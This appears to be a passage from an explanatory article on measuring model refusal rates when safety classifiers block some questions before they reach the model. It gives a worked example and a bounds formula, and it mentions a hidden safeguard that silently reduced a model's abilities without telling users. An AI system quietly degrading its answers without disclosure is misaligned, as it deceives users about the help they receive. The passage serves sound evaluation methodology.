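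The hidden safeguard on frontier model development led to a similar confusion. Understanding AI quotes Nathan Lambert's view that a model that "gets less intelligent automatically without notifying me is categorically misaligned". This is a fair criticism of the product, because users would have received worse answers without knowing it. But it would be weak evidence about Claude's character, since Anthropic's staff had decided to reduce the model's abilities.

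Researchers who mistake a classifier's blocks for the model's refusals can distort their results. Suppose a team sends 1,000 biology questions to a model. A classifier blocks 300 before they reach the model, and the model refuses 14 of the other 700. If the team counts every failure as a refusal by the model, it will report a refusal rate of 31.4 percent, although the model refused only 2 percent of the questions that reached it.

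Neither figure is the model's refusal rate for all 1,000 questions, because nobody knows how it would have responded to the 300. If a classifier blocks a share b of the questions and the model refuses a share r of the rest, the model's own rate lies between:

(1 − b) × r and (1 − b) × r + b

In this example, that is between 1.4 and 31.4 percent. The blocked questions probably looked more dangerous than the others, so the team can't assume the 2 percent applies to them. To narrow the range, the team would have to test the model with the classifiers off, as SecureBio did with GPT-6.2 Astra.

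The same mistake can make a model look safer than it is. Someone who tested the early version of GPT-6.2 Astra only with its full safeguards could have thought the model was refusing when the classifiers were blocking its answers.
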